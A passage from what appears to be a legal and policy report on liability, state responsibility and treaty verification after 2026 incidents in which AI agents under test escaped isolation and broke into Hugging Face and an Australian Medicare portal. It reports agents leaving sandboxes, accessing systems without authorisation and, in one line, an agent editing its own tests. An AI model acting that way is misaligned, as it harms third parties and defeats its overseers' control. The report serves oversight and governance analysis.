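where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose that better isolation for a test costs $2 million and would prevent a break-in that does $50 million of damage. If a developer could reasonably put the chance of a break-in at 1 per cent, the expected loss is $500,000 and skipping the precaution is defensible. If other developers' agents have already escaped from similar tests and a reasonable estimate is 10 per cent, the expected loss is $5 million and skipping it is negligent. Juries rarely calculate like this, but the numbers show what a first incident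 changes. The precaution costs the same as before, and the developer can no longer claim that it had no reason to expect trouble.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told AFP that OpenAI could point to the lack of precedent if someone sued it, but that later defendants could not. Proving foreseeability "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen", he said. Foreseeability would matter much less under strict liability, which some lawyers favor and which would make developers pay for the damage their agents do even if they took every reasonable precaution.

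Criminal liability requires a guiltier state of mind. Under the usual American definition, a person is reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Calo doubts that a prosecution over Hugging Face would succeed. Mondaq (2026) is more open to it, because one clause of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, punishes a person who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and recklessly causes damage. A prosecutor could argue that OpenAI was reckless to run a skilled hacking model with its safeguards off and a route to the internet.

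Under this clause, recklessness is enough for the damage, but the access itself must be intentional. Nothing OpenAI has disclosed suggests that any employee meant the agents to enter Hugging Face. Mondaq cites the case of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program spread across university and military computers in 1988. The appeal court upheld his conviction even though the program had acted without further direction from him. But Morris wrote the program to get into other people's computers, whereas OpenAI was trying to contain its agents, though it did so poorly. The precedent would fit better if a developer kept running such tests after learning that its agents were getting out.

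### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. No court has ruled on his allegations. OpenAI has replied that he "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major developer has found (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

Bonta makes two claims, and neither depends on SB 53. The first is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and let agents enter other organisations' systems, including the Australian government's, without permission. The second is public nuisance, which covers harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI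 as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value.

Foreseeability is central here too. Bonta alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known flaws (Engadget, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, 2026). He also cites the agent that escaped from a training run on 20 September. OpenAI allegedly detected the escape within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours before human reviewers stepped in. If that is true, the September incident may be harder to defend than the much larger attack in July, because OpenAI had already been warned by the time it happened.

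The state alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* notes that the company had publicly reported 27 incidents when Bonta filed the suit, and that the larger figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. If the allegation is accurate, an ordinary investigation by a state prosecutor, who had subpoenaed OpenAI in October, uncovered about three times as many incidents as the company had disclosed publicly.

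Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them. He also seeks a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would come to only $400,000. The court could count violations differently and reach a much larger total, but the order is the greater threat because a judge could use it to impose the monitoring and isolation that no California official can demand under SB 53.

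Federal investigators are also relying on general law. Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) that an official at the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, had confirmed an industry-wide investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The commission has not announced any findings.

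### Courts, licensed verifiers or public regulators

Supporters of liability can point out that it doesn't require anyone to predict the next failure or define a frontier model. Developers know their own systems best, and having to pay for the damage gives them a reason to look for the cheapest way to prevent it. Congress could strengthen that incentive. Crowell & Moring list two bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, that would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue developers and operators.

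But no company can pay more than it has. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a disaster that does $10 trillion of damage. The expected loss is $10 billion a year, so society should be willing to spend up to that much to prevent it. A developer worth $1 trillion can lose at most $1 trillion, so its expected loss is $1 billion a year, and it has no financial reason to spend more. In a disaster bad enough to destroy the courts, it would pay nothing. Weil proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have been much worse. That would help, provided victims sue after such accidents, but Hugging Face's chief executive said in July that his company would not take legal action for the time being.

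Licensed private verifiers could act before anyone is hurt. Fathom, which has promoted the idea for years, argues that technology moves too fast for fixed rules. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would set one standard, the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk, and license competing organisations to develop tests for it. It could revoke the licence of any verifier whose work proved unreliable. The June draft would have required auditors to check the largest developers every six months, with full access to their records, staff and systems, far more access than OpenAI has granted its embedded assessors.

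Like any private auditor, a verifier risks capture, meaning it may come to serve the company that chooses and pays it. California's safeguards against this became weaker as its bills went through the legislature. SB 813 does offer real protection by barring payments that depend on an audit's result. But an early version of AB 1405 made auditors wait 12 months before taking a job with a company they had audited, while the final version only stops them from seeking or accepting one during the audit, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Verifiers can also depend on companies for access to their models. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach used about $400,000 worth of model access that OpenAI provided free, according to an article posted by Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, *California is deciding who may verify AI*.

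Revoking verifiers' licences is of limited use as a remedy because catastrophes are rare. Suppose each developer checked by a careful verifier has a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe each year, and each developer checked by a careless one has a 3 per cent chance. If each verifier has five clients for five years, the careful one has a 78 per cent chance of a clean record (0.99^25) and the careless one still has a 47 per cent chance (0.97^25). A government that judged verifiers by results would often have to wait for a disaster to tell them apart. It would do better to repeat a sample of their audits itself, which requires its own experts.

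SB 813 also shows how verification can undermine liability. Its first version gave developers a complete defence in injury cases if a certified verifier had approved their model. A later draft reduced this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the victim could try to rebut. In the final law, an audit is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. The final rule is the right one, because the original would have given developers a strong reason to look for the most lenient verifier.

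Regulators do not depend on developers for income, and they can compel a company to hand over evidence it would rather withhold. Only a public authority can legitimately order a company to stop work that it wants to continue. Critics usually object that governments lack the expertise to use these powers well. Developers pay their staff far more than governments do and know their own models much better. An official who misunderstands a test result could halt something harmless or approve something dangerous.

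The objection is serious, but Britain's AI Security Institute has shown that a government can employ people who test frontier models at a high level. This depends partly on money. The June draft offered $300 million over three years to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that would have overseen the audits. That is less than the maximum European fine OpenAI could face on $20 billion of revenue. People with the skills to do this testing are scarcer than money. Since Ziosi's study of how to implement SB 53, one of its writers has moved to California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, another to Anthropic, and an adviser to OpenAI.

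Officials also need less expertise if they can make the developer explain itself. In late June, a regulator would not have needed to understand ExploitGym to demand that OpenAI explain why supposedly isolated agents had a message board, or to insist that the run stay paused until someone could answer. No American regulator had the power to do either quickly, and the laws passed since then will not give any regulator that power.

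## What existing international law requires of states

Several American states can make OpenAI report some incidents to their own officials, but none of their laws entitles Australia to anything. International law determines what the United States owes Australia for the conduct of an American company's AI agent. The main text on this question is the Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission (ILC), a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The Articles are not a treaty, but international courts treat most of them as statements of customary international law.

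Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. The conduct can be an action or an omission, so Australia could make either of two arguments about the Medicare portal. It could claim that the break-in was an act of the United States, which requires attributing the agent's conduct to the United States. Or it could claim that the US government breached its duty of due diligence by failing to take reasonable steps to prevent harm from its territory, in which case the United States would be responsible for its own omission and not for the agent's conduct.

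### When a company's conduct counts as the state's

A state is not normally responsible for what private people and companies do. The Articles make several exceptions, and four of them could apply to an AI developer.

| Ground for attribution | What Australia would have to show | The Medicare access |
|---|---|---|
| State organ (Article 4) | The actor is part of the state, such as a ministry, an army or a local authority | OpenAI is a private company |
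| Delegated authority (Article 5) | The law empowers the actor to exercise governmental authority, and it was acting in that capacity | No known law gave OpenAI such authority for this task |
| Instructions, direction or control (Article 8) | The actor was in fact following the state's instructions, or the state directed or controlled the conduct | No sign of either |
| Adoption (Article 11) | The state acknowledged the conduct and adopted it as its own | The United States has not done so |

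The Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent* notes that nobody has suggested the US government ordered the intrusion, and that OpenAI does not appear to have ordered it either.

Article 5 covers private actors only when they use powers that normally belong to the state. The ILC's examples include private guards in a public prison, who have such powers over prisoners. A developer that sells a model to a ministry is only supplying a product and does not use such powers.

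Control under Article 8 is also hard to prove. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, held that the United States' financing, training and equipping of the contra rebels did not make the rebels' abuses American acts. Nicaragua would have had to show that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the abuses took place. Ordinary regulation of a developer falls far short of that. The White House influenced OpenAI's business when it told the company to pause a release, but it did not direct what an agent did during an evaluation.

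The answer could change if a government were the customer. Suppose a US agency had hired OpenAI to research health spending abroad, and the agent had broken into the portal to get the figures. The agency could say it never asked for a break-in. Under the ILC's commentary, the test is whether the unauthorised conduct was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. Breaking into a statistics site to get statistics looks incidental, so Australia would have a reasonable case. Because agents choose their own steps, this question will probably come up often when governments hire developers.

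If the agency ran the agent itself, the case for attribution would be stronger still, because Article 7 attributes an organ's conduct to the state even when the organ exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions. Nuno Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity, argues that a state which deploys AI in cyber operations is responsible for the reasonably foreseeable consequences, whatever it intended. He thinks opaque systems strengthen the case for such objective tests, because the evidence needed to reconstruct anyone's intentions may not exist.

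A state must do more than approve of private conduct to adopt it as its own. After militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in November 1979, Iran's leaders first praised them and later decreed that the occupation would continue until the United States handed over the former Shah. The ICJ held that the decree, but not the earlier praise, turned the occupation into an act of the Iranian state. An American president would therefore not adopt the conduct of OpenAI's agent by defending the company after an incident, but might do so by ordering the company to keep and use the data.

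### Whether the access breached Australia's sovereignty

Even if Australia could attribute the access to the United States, it would still have to identify an obligation that the access breached. The most obvious one is the obligation to respect sovereignty, a state's exclusive authority over its own territory. For example, police from one country may not make an arrest in another without permission. States disagree about how far this rule applies when someone enters a computer from abroad.

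Britain's attorney general, Jeremy Wright, said in 2018 that he was not persuaded that sovereignty creates a specific prohibition on cyber activity beyond the existing ban on intervention. That ban covers coercion in matters a state is entitled to decide for itself, such as its elections or economic policy. France took a broader position in 2019, saying that another state's cyberattack on French digital systems breaches French sovereignty. In 2020 the Pentagon's top lawyer, Paul Ney, said that an infringement of sovereignty in cyberspace does not always violate international law. States that spy on each other's networks have a reason not to treat every unauthorised login as a violation.

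The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential study by a group of international lawyers, seeks a middle position. In its view, a state's remote operation breaches sovereignty if it causes physical damage, stops equipment from working, or interferes with inherently governmental functions. The group could not agree on whether operations with lesser effects also breach sovereignty.

The Medicare access is one of the disputed cases. According to Common Dreams' *Australian Officials Investigating OpenAI's Hacking of Country's Universal Healthcare System Portal* (2026), the agent read non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. Nobody has reported that the portal stopped working. If a state had done the same, France could call it a breach. Britain would look for coercion and find none in an attempt to collect spending figures. Under the *Tallinn Manual*'s approach, Australia could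 argue that publishing health statistics is a governmental function, but it would have to show that the agent interfered with that function and did not merely read the results.

### How due diligence developed

Due diligence does not depend on attribution, and several of its leading cases concern private companies.

In the 1920s and 1930s, a privately owned smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, released sulphur dioxide that drifted across the border and damaged crops and trees in Washington State. An arbitral tribunal held in 1941 that no state may permit the use of its territory in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state. This rule applied only if the consequences were serious and the injury was established by clear and convincing evidence.

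The Corfu Channel case (1949), which added a knowledge requirement, arose after two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters and more than 40 sailors died. The ICJ did not find that Albania had laid the mines, but it held that a state must not knowingly allow people to use its territory for "acts contrary to the rights of other States". UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026) derives two requirements from the judgment: the state must know of the potential harm, and reasonable action by the state must have a real possibility of preventing or reducing it.

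Britain could not prove directly that Albanian officials knew about the mines, and the court noted that the mines' presence in Albanian waters did not by itself prove it. But the court let Britain rely on circumstantial evidence, since Albania alone controlled the territory where better evidence might be. Albania watched the channel closely, and its lookouts could hardly have missed people laying mines, so the court inferred that Albania knew. Yet Albania had failed to warn approaching ships.

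In Pulp Mills (2010), Argentina sued Uruguay for authorising mills on the river between them. The ICJ said that due diligence requires a state to adopt appropriate rules, enforce them with some vigilance and monitor public and private operators. If a planned industrial activity may do significant harm across a border, the state must also ensure that an environmental impact assessment takes place before the activity begins, and must monitor the effects afterwards. The court found that Uruguay had failed to inform and negotiate with Argentina as their river treaty required, but that Argentina had not proved that Uruguay broke its obligations to prevent pollution.

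The ICJ confirmed in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change that a state may breach its duty of due diligence by failing to regulate private emitters. The duty remains an obligation of conduct, so a state that makes a proper effort has complied even if harm occurs.

### What Australia would have to prove

Applied to the Medicare access, these cases suggest that Australia would have to show five things.

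1. **The source of the harm was on American territory or otherwise under US jurisdiction.** This should be easy, since OpenAI is an American company under American law, even if some of its servers are elsewhere.
2. **The access affected Australia's rights and caused enough harm.** The arbitrators in Trail Smelter required serious consequences. The ILC's 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm require "significant" harm, which the commentary defines as more than detectable but not necessarily serious. Aggregate statistics and file names are probably not enough.
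3. **The US government knew about the risk or should have known.** OpenAI itself did not discover the access until August, so officials could hardly have known about it in June. Australia would have to argue that they should have foreseen something like it.
4. **The government could have done something.** It could not have stopped an intrusion it had not heard of, but it could have required developers to monitor agents with internet access.
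5. **It failed to do what was reasonable.** Congress had passed no law on frontier AI safety. But California's law was already in force, and international law treats California's legislature as an organ of the United States.

Australia would probably lose on harm and knowledge. It would also have to persuade the United States that the duty applies in cyberspace at all. In 2015, a UN group of governmental experts agreed that states should not knowingly let their territory be used for wrongful acts by digital means, but made this a voluntary norm. France and the Netherlands regard due diligence in cyberspace as binding. Britain has replied that states provide evidence against a customary rule when they describe a norm as non-binding.

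UNIDIR reports that, under the experts' 2021 report, a state knows of a wrongful act if it is "aware" of it or has been "notified in good faith", and is not required to monitor all digital activity on its territory. In its own published position, Australia similarly expects a state to take reasonable steps if it is aware of a wrongful act from its territory and able to end it. By that standard, the United States had nothing left to stop in August, because the access had ended.

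Another difficulty is that the norm refers to internationally wrongful acts, and a private company's break-in is not normally one, because international law does not attribute it to a state. The 2021 report includes non-state actors, so the sensible reading is that the norm covers acts that would be wrongful if the host state had committed them. States that deny a general rule of sovereignty in cyberspace could still say that the Medicare access would not have been wrongful even if the host state had carried it out.

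The International Law Commission added due diligence to its programme as a general subject in 2025. In her first report, in April 2026, the special rapporteur on the subject, Penelope Ridings, acknowledged that the concept's legal character is unclear. She may look at how it applies to digital technology.

### Does an opaque system reduce the duty?

Knowledge would be a problem in most disputes about frontier AI. The general argument runs as follows.

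1. A state breaches its duty of due diligence only if it fails to act against a risk that it knew about or should have known about.
2. A state should have known about a risk only if a reasonable inquiry would have revealed it.
3. A reasonable inquiry often cannot reveal what a frontier AI system will do, because nobody can read its behaviour from its weights and tests cover only some situations.
4. Therefore states often neither know nor should know about the harm such systems will cause.
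5. Therefore due diligence often requires nothing of them, and it requires less as systems become more opaque.

The conclusion would reward governments for hosting the systems that people understand least. But premise 1 is well supported. In the *Bosnian Genocide* case (2007), for example, the ICJ held that a state's duty to prevent genocide begins when the state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk. The ILC's commentary on preventing harm also says that a state does not generally bear the risk of unforeseeable consequences.

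The argument mistakenly uses "risk" in two senses. Premise 3 is true of the risk that a particular agent will break into a particular site, but due diligence usually concerns the risk of a kind of harm. Canada did not need to know when the wind would carry fumes to a particular farm. Similarly, if a company's agents occasionally break into outside systems, its regulator should expect more break-ins, even if nobody can predict which tasks will cause them.

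*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* makes a related point about American negligence law, arguing that courts would misallocate responsibility if they excused a developer because the exact path to the harm was new or obscure. Marques gives the example of Stuxnet, malware reportedly aimed at particular industrial equipment that spread much further. He argues that the spread was foreseeable because such software carries that risk.

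This reply works only if the state could have known about the general kind of harm. To argue that the state could have known, Australia could cite a duty to assess risks beforehand, the precautionary principle, and the incidents of 2026.

#### Assessing the risk beforehand

The ILC's commentary says that a state's duty covers activities it already recognises as risky and also requires it to take appropriate, ongoing measures to identify others. A government therefore cannot rely on its ignorance of a risk if it never inquired. This weakens premise 2, because a state that made no inquiry may have breached its duty regardless of what the inquiry would have found.

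A state must make a preliminary assessment of whether a project poses a risk of significant harm, and a full assessment if it does. This requirement addresses the objection that the reasoning is circular because the duty to assess an activity arises only if there is already some risk. The ICJ applied it in 2015, when Nicaragua complained about a road that Costa Rica had built along a border river. The court found that Costa Rica had breached its duty by not doing a full assessment, even though Nicaragua had not proved significant harm. That precedent would help a country like Australia, whose losses were small.

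For AI, the preliminary step could be simple. Before a company tests a capable agent on the open internet, an official could ask what would stop the agent from breaking into a site that blocked it, and who would notice if it did. Only a few companies run the most capable systems, so asking them would be consistent with the 2021 report, which does not require states to monitor all digital activity.

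An assessment can miss dangerous capabilities, because tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In Pulp Mills, the court left the content of an assessment largely to each state, so a government could comply by carrying out a superficial one. Extending the duty to software also relies on analogy, since the court was discussing industrial activities and the environment, and the ILC limited its 2001 articles on prevention to harm through "physical consequences". An AI-enabled attack that shut down a power station might qualify, but not one that only copied files.

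#### Precaution

The best-known statement of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted in 1992. Under it, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. El Espectador's *ONU da alerta roja por uso de IA* applies this reasoning to AI, arguing that it would be unreasonable to wait for certainty about a catastrophe before building institutions to prevent it.

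Precaution would change the effect of premise 3 for a state that hosts developers, because uncertainty about what a system will do would no longer excuse inaction once there was a credible threat of serious harm. Building precaution into due diligence has some legal support. In 2011 the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea called the precautionary approach an integral part of the due diligence that states owe when they sponsor deep-sea mining. It also saw a trend towards making the approach part of customary law.

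The precautionary principle's legal status remains disputed even in environmental law, and no international court has applied it to AI. In Pulp Mills, the ICJ accepted that precaution might help to interpret the river treaty but refused to shift the burden of proof to Uruguay. Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration also requires a threat of serious or irreversible damage. That condition would cover a possible AI-assisted biological attack but not an intrusion into a statistics portal.

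Even where the precautionary principle applies, it gives a government little guidance. A rule that delays a dangerous model may also delay its use in medicine or cyber defence, and the government is uncertain about both the harms it would prevent and the benefits it would delay. The principle supports measures that impose little burden, such as keeping reliable logs or isolating hazardous tests, more strongly than halting development altogether.

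#### The notice given by the incidents of 2026

By the end of September 2026, the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's three incidents and the Medicare access were all public, so no government hosting a frontier developer could plausibly claim not to know that agents under test sometimes break into outside systems. Law professor Ryan Calo made the same point to AFP about future lawsuits against developers.

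Past incidents can also raise the standard of care. The Seabed Disputes Chamber said that measures once considered diligent enough may no longer be so in light of new scientific or technological knowledge. If an American company's agent got into another foreign portal in 2027, and the United States had still not required developers to monitor such agents, Australia would have a much stronger argument than it has about the June 2026 incident.

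The 2021 report refers to a wrongful act that someone is carrying out, so a state that accepts only a narrow duty could insist on notice of the particular intrusion before it has to act. A past break-in gives states notice that break-ins can happen, but much less notice of a kind of failure that no model has yet shown. Unless all governments have a duty to inquire, those whose developers publish their incidents will also receive more notice than those whose developers do not.

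The opacity of AI systems therefore gives the United States a fairly good defence for what happened in June 2026, but a poor one if it happened again. Opacity remains a strong defence when a system does something of a kind nobody had reason to expect. In that case, a foreign government would have to show that the host state never seriously tried to look for the danger.

### The Council of Europe's convention on AI

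All these rules predate modern AI. The first binding treaty on AI is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened it for signature in September 2024. According to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024), the treaty covers AI systems from design to decommissioning, and non-European countries can join.

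The convention requires each party to ensure that activities involving AI are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its general principles include transparency, oversight, accountability, privacy and reliability. Parties must provide remedies for violations of human rights and adopt measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks. They must also consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban. A Conference of the Parties would discuss how they were implementing the convention, but it would have no power to punish anyone.

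These duties fall on states, and they apply fully to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, Article 3 lets each party either apply the convention's main principles and obligations or address the risks through "other appropriate measures". According to the declarations collected in Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Norway will apply the main obligations to private companies, while Ukraine will take other measures. The EU will apply the obligations through its AI Act, so the convention would add little to the rules a developer selling in Europe already faces.

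The convention's exemptions exclude much of what matters for frontier AI. The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still comply with international law. It also exempts research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Many internal systems could fall under this exemption. Australia might argue that testing an agent on the open internet could cause such interference, but an intrusion that reached no personal records would be weak support for that argument.

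The treaty does not yet bind anyone as a party. To enter into force, it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. As of late October 2026 it had 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU, on 15 May according to Council of Europe (2026). The EU is not a Council of Europe member, so at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from member states. The United States and Britain have signed but not ratified. Australia and China have not signed.

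Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) reports the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh's view that the convention is "expressive hard law", a binding treaty in form that so far works mainly as a signal, letting governments improve their reputations without changing their laws. A signature still has some legal effect, because Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires a signatory not to defeat a treaty's object and purpose while it decides whether to ratify. It would be hard to argue that the United States breached this duty by failing to prevent one company's agent from entering a portal.

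### Can general rules guide a developer?

Lawyers disagree about whether these gaps require new rules or better use of existing ones. Just Security's *AI Governance in the Age of Uncertainty* argues for better use of existing rules. International law is mostly technology-neutral, so states can interpret general rules such as due diligence and non-intervention to cover new inventions, as the ICJ did when it applied the laws of war to nuclear weapons. New treaties take years to negotiate, technology may overtake them, and governments may agree to weaker standards for AI than existing law imposes in order to reach consensus.

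Lee (2026) argues in *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?* that existing law works for AI only while AI stays within the limits people set, because regulators treat it as a tool and hold people responsible for its use. A post on Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, argues that the missing element is institutional and that no single state or industry group can supply it. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, call for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI in response to warnings from AI companies' own leaders.

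Lee's objection is weaker against due diligence than against rules that depend on a human decision. A state's duty to supervise a hazard, such as smoke from a smelter, does not depend on whether the hazard can follow instructions. The more serious problem is that "reasonable steps" is too vague for a government to know how quickly a developer should report a break-in, or for an engineer to know how to isolate an agent.

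General rules can produce detailed requirements. In Trail Smelter, the arbitrators awarded compensation, but they also brought in scientists, ran trials over several growing seasons, and set limits on hourly emissions that varied with the weather and the time of year. They ordered the smelter to install instruments that recorded the gas. An equivalent ruling for AI might specify which logs a developer must keep and when it must shut an agent down.

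But the United States and Canada began dealing with the smelter through official channels in the 1920s, and the final award came in 1941, while frontier developers now replace their models every few months. The arbitrators also had authority only because both governments had consented. The ICJ needs consent too, and the United States withdrew its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction in 1985, during the Nicaragua case. Australia could ask the United States to arbitrate, but on the day Albanese made the Medicare access public, he took his complaint to Sam Altman.

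## New international agreements and how compliance could be checked

Existing law gives Australia a weak case over the Medicare portal. A new agreement could give it a definite right, such as the right to be told within three days about any break-in by an American developer's AI agent. Australia would then need a way to check whether the United States was complying, because a month without reports could mean either that there were no break-ins or that one had been concealed.

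Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others are complying. It is separate from enforcement, which is how they respond to violations.

### What makes an obligation checkable

If two governments agreed that their developers must "prevent loss of control", they would soon disagree about what the phrase covers, as people did about the Hugging Face breach. A better obligation is "no agent in a hacking test has a route to the internet", because it is clear what would violate it and a violation leaves traces in network records. Inspectors must also be able to find those traces early enough for the other side to respond, and without learning secrets the host refuses to share.

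*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how to turn broad governance goals into concrete claims. Amodo's advocacy post, *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, gives an example of such a claim: "This compute is only being used for inference and not training". Inference means running a finished model.

How good the checks must be depends on what a cheat could gain. Let q be the chance that a violation comes to light, G the violator's gain if it stays hidden, and L the violator's loss if it does not. Cheating stops paying when

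q × L > (1 − q) × G, or q > G / (G + L)

A chance of detection just over 50 per cent is enough if the gain and the loss are equal, but it has to exceed 99 per cent if the gain is 99 times the loss. Governments don't calculate this neatly, but the formula shows why some agreements need far better verification than others. A state gains little by hiding one small break-in, so modest checks could support a duty to report. A state that secretly kept developing AI after its rival had stopped might expect a decisive advantage, so an agreement to stop would need nearly perfect checks.

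### Four things an agreement could regulate

| Object | Example of an obligation | How visible it is from outside | How closely it tracks danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and computing power | Register every large cluster of AI chips | Fairly visible | Loosely |
| Training runs | No run above a set number of operations | Partly visible, with access to the data centre | Better, but less so each year |
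| Development procedures | Isolate hacking tests and keep their logs | Hardly visible without inspectors inside the company | Closely for known kinds of failure |
| A model's behaviour | The model does not attack outside systems | Not visible, and hard to establish even from inside | Most closely |

Chips are the easiest to observe because they are physical objects that few companies can make. A Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced ones. Large clusters also need a lot of electricity. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40 per cent of that in training. A run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in the American state laws, would therefore take

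10^26 / (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds

or about 2.9 million chip-days. To finish in 100 days, a developer would need 29,000 chips drawing roughly 40 megawatts, as much as some 30,000 American homes. A site that size is hard to hide from satellites and electricity companies.

But the chips' location doesn't reveal what they are being used for or who is using them. The same chips can train a dangerous model or run a chatbot that answers schoolchildren's questions. Customers can also rent computing power from another country, which is why the US Commerce Department moved in November to restrict Chinese companies' use of chips in overseas data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

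An agreement on training runs addresses the danger more directly, and inspectors could check a declared run by repeating parts of it. Suppose the developer saves 1,001 checkpoints, which divide the run into 1,000 segments. Inspectors choose 30 of these segments at random, repeat the training from the checkpoint at the start of each, and check whether the result matches the next checkpoint, allowing for small rounding differences between chips. This takes 3 per cent of the original computation. If the developer had falsified a tenth of the segments, the inspectors would have a 96 per cent chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.9^30).

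That verifies the run the developer declared but doesn't rule out a secret one. To do that, inspectors would have to account for everything the chips did. If a country has a million H100s and inspectors can account for 97 per cent of their work, the remaining 3 per cent is the work of 30,000 chips, enough for a secret run of 10^26 operations in 100 days. Training can also look a lot like ordinary use, because in reinforcement learning a model spends much of its time generating attempts at tasks.

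The failures of 2026 were failures of procedure. A satellite can't show whether a hacking test has an internet connection or whether the engineer on call ignored an alert, so inspectors would need the kind of access that auditors have had trouble getting from OpenAI. They could then read logs, interview staff and try to get out of a supposedly sealed environment themselves. But a company could learn to satisfy the inspectors with paperwork.

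An obligation about how AI systems behave would be the most direct kind, but also the hardest to check. Tests of GPT-6 Astra by OpenAI and by Britain's AI Security Institute supported opposite conclusions, even though the two organisations were cooperating. Rival governments would have more reason to dispute each other's results, and a government that tested a rival's model for hacking skill would also learn how to use it.

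The things outsiders can observe most easily, such as chips, therefore reveal the least about danger. The most promising design tracks chips to identify which companies and data centres need scrutiny, but places the main legal duties on how companies develop their systems. An inspector with access to the scoring program and the logs might, for example, find an agent that edits its own tests, which a count of chips would never reveal.

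### Verification between the United States and China

On 24 November 2026, the Safe AI Forum published a paper by Shih and colleagues, a group of Chinese and Western researchers. They draw on lessons from past cooperation to examine how far the two countries that matter most can cooperate.

Arms control offers the fullest record of verification between rivals. Under the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors were stationed permanently outside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet inspectors outside one in Utah. They could check what left each factory without trusting the other side or seeing the missiles' designs.

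The United States and China have less experience of cooperating on verification. In the 1990s their nuclear weapons laboratories worked together on techniques for arms control, and in 1998 they demonstrated a system in Beijing for guarding and accounting for nuclear material. The programme ended soon afterwards, amid accusations in Congress that China had stolen American nuclear secrets. Technical staff on both sides had managed to work together, but politicians did not find a way to protect that work from wider disputes.

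Shih and colleagues discuss oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, which they regard as complementary. Each could help check a claim that a data centre has hosted no training run above an agreed size. Oversight could involve inspectors who visit, read records and question engineers. A proof could use the repeated segments described above, or a cryptographic method that confirms a calculation without revealing its contents. Infrastructure-based verification could use devices on the chips, the network or the power supply to record how the machines are working.

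Inspections, proofs of training and power meters would each make up for some of another's weaknesses. Engineers can lie to an inspector, but they can't easily fake the arithmetic of a training run, which a proof would check. A proof covers only the work that the developer submits, while a power meter also registers undisclosed work. The meter can't identify that work, so inspectors would still have to visit and ask about it.

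The paper is cautious about how soon its mechanisms could work. Some are more mature than others, and practical arrangements that both sides accept will need more research, testing and discussion with governments and industry. Much of the necessary equipment does not exist yet or has never been tested against someone determined to cheat. Both countries also have to trust the research, because a monitoring device designed in one country and installed in the other's data centres could easily be used to spy. This is a reason to start joint development well before anyone signs an agreement that depends on it.

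### The analogy with nuclear inspectors

People who want an international inspectorate for AI often model it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that checks whether states divert nuclear material to weapons.

1. The IAEA can verify nuclear commitments between states that distrust each other.
2. It can do so because a bomb requires scarce physical material, which inspectors can count and which takes large facilities to produce.
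3. Frontier AI also requires something scarce and physical, namely advanced chips in large data centres.
4. Therefore a similar agency could verify commitments about frontier AI.

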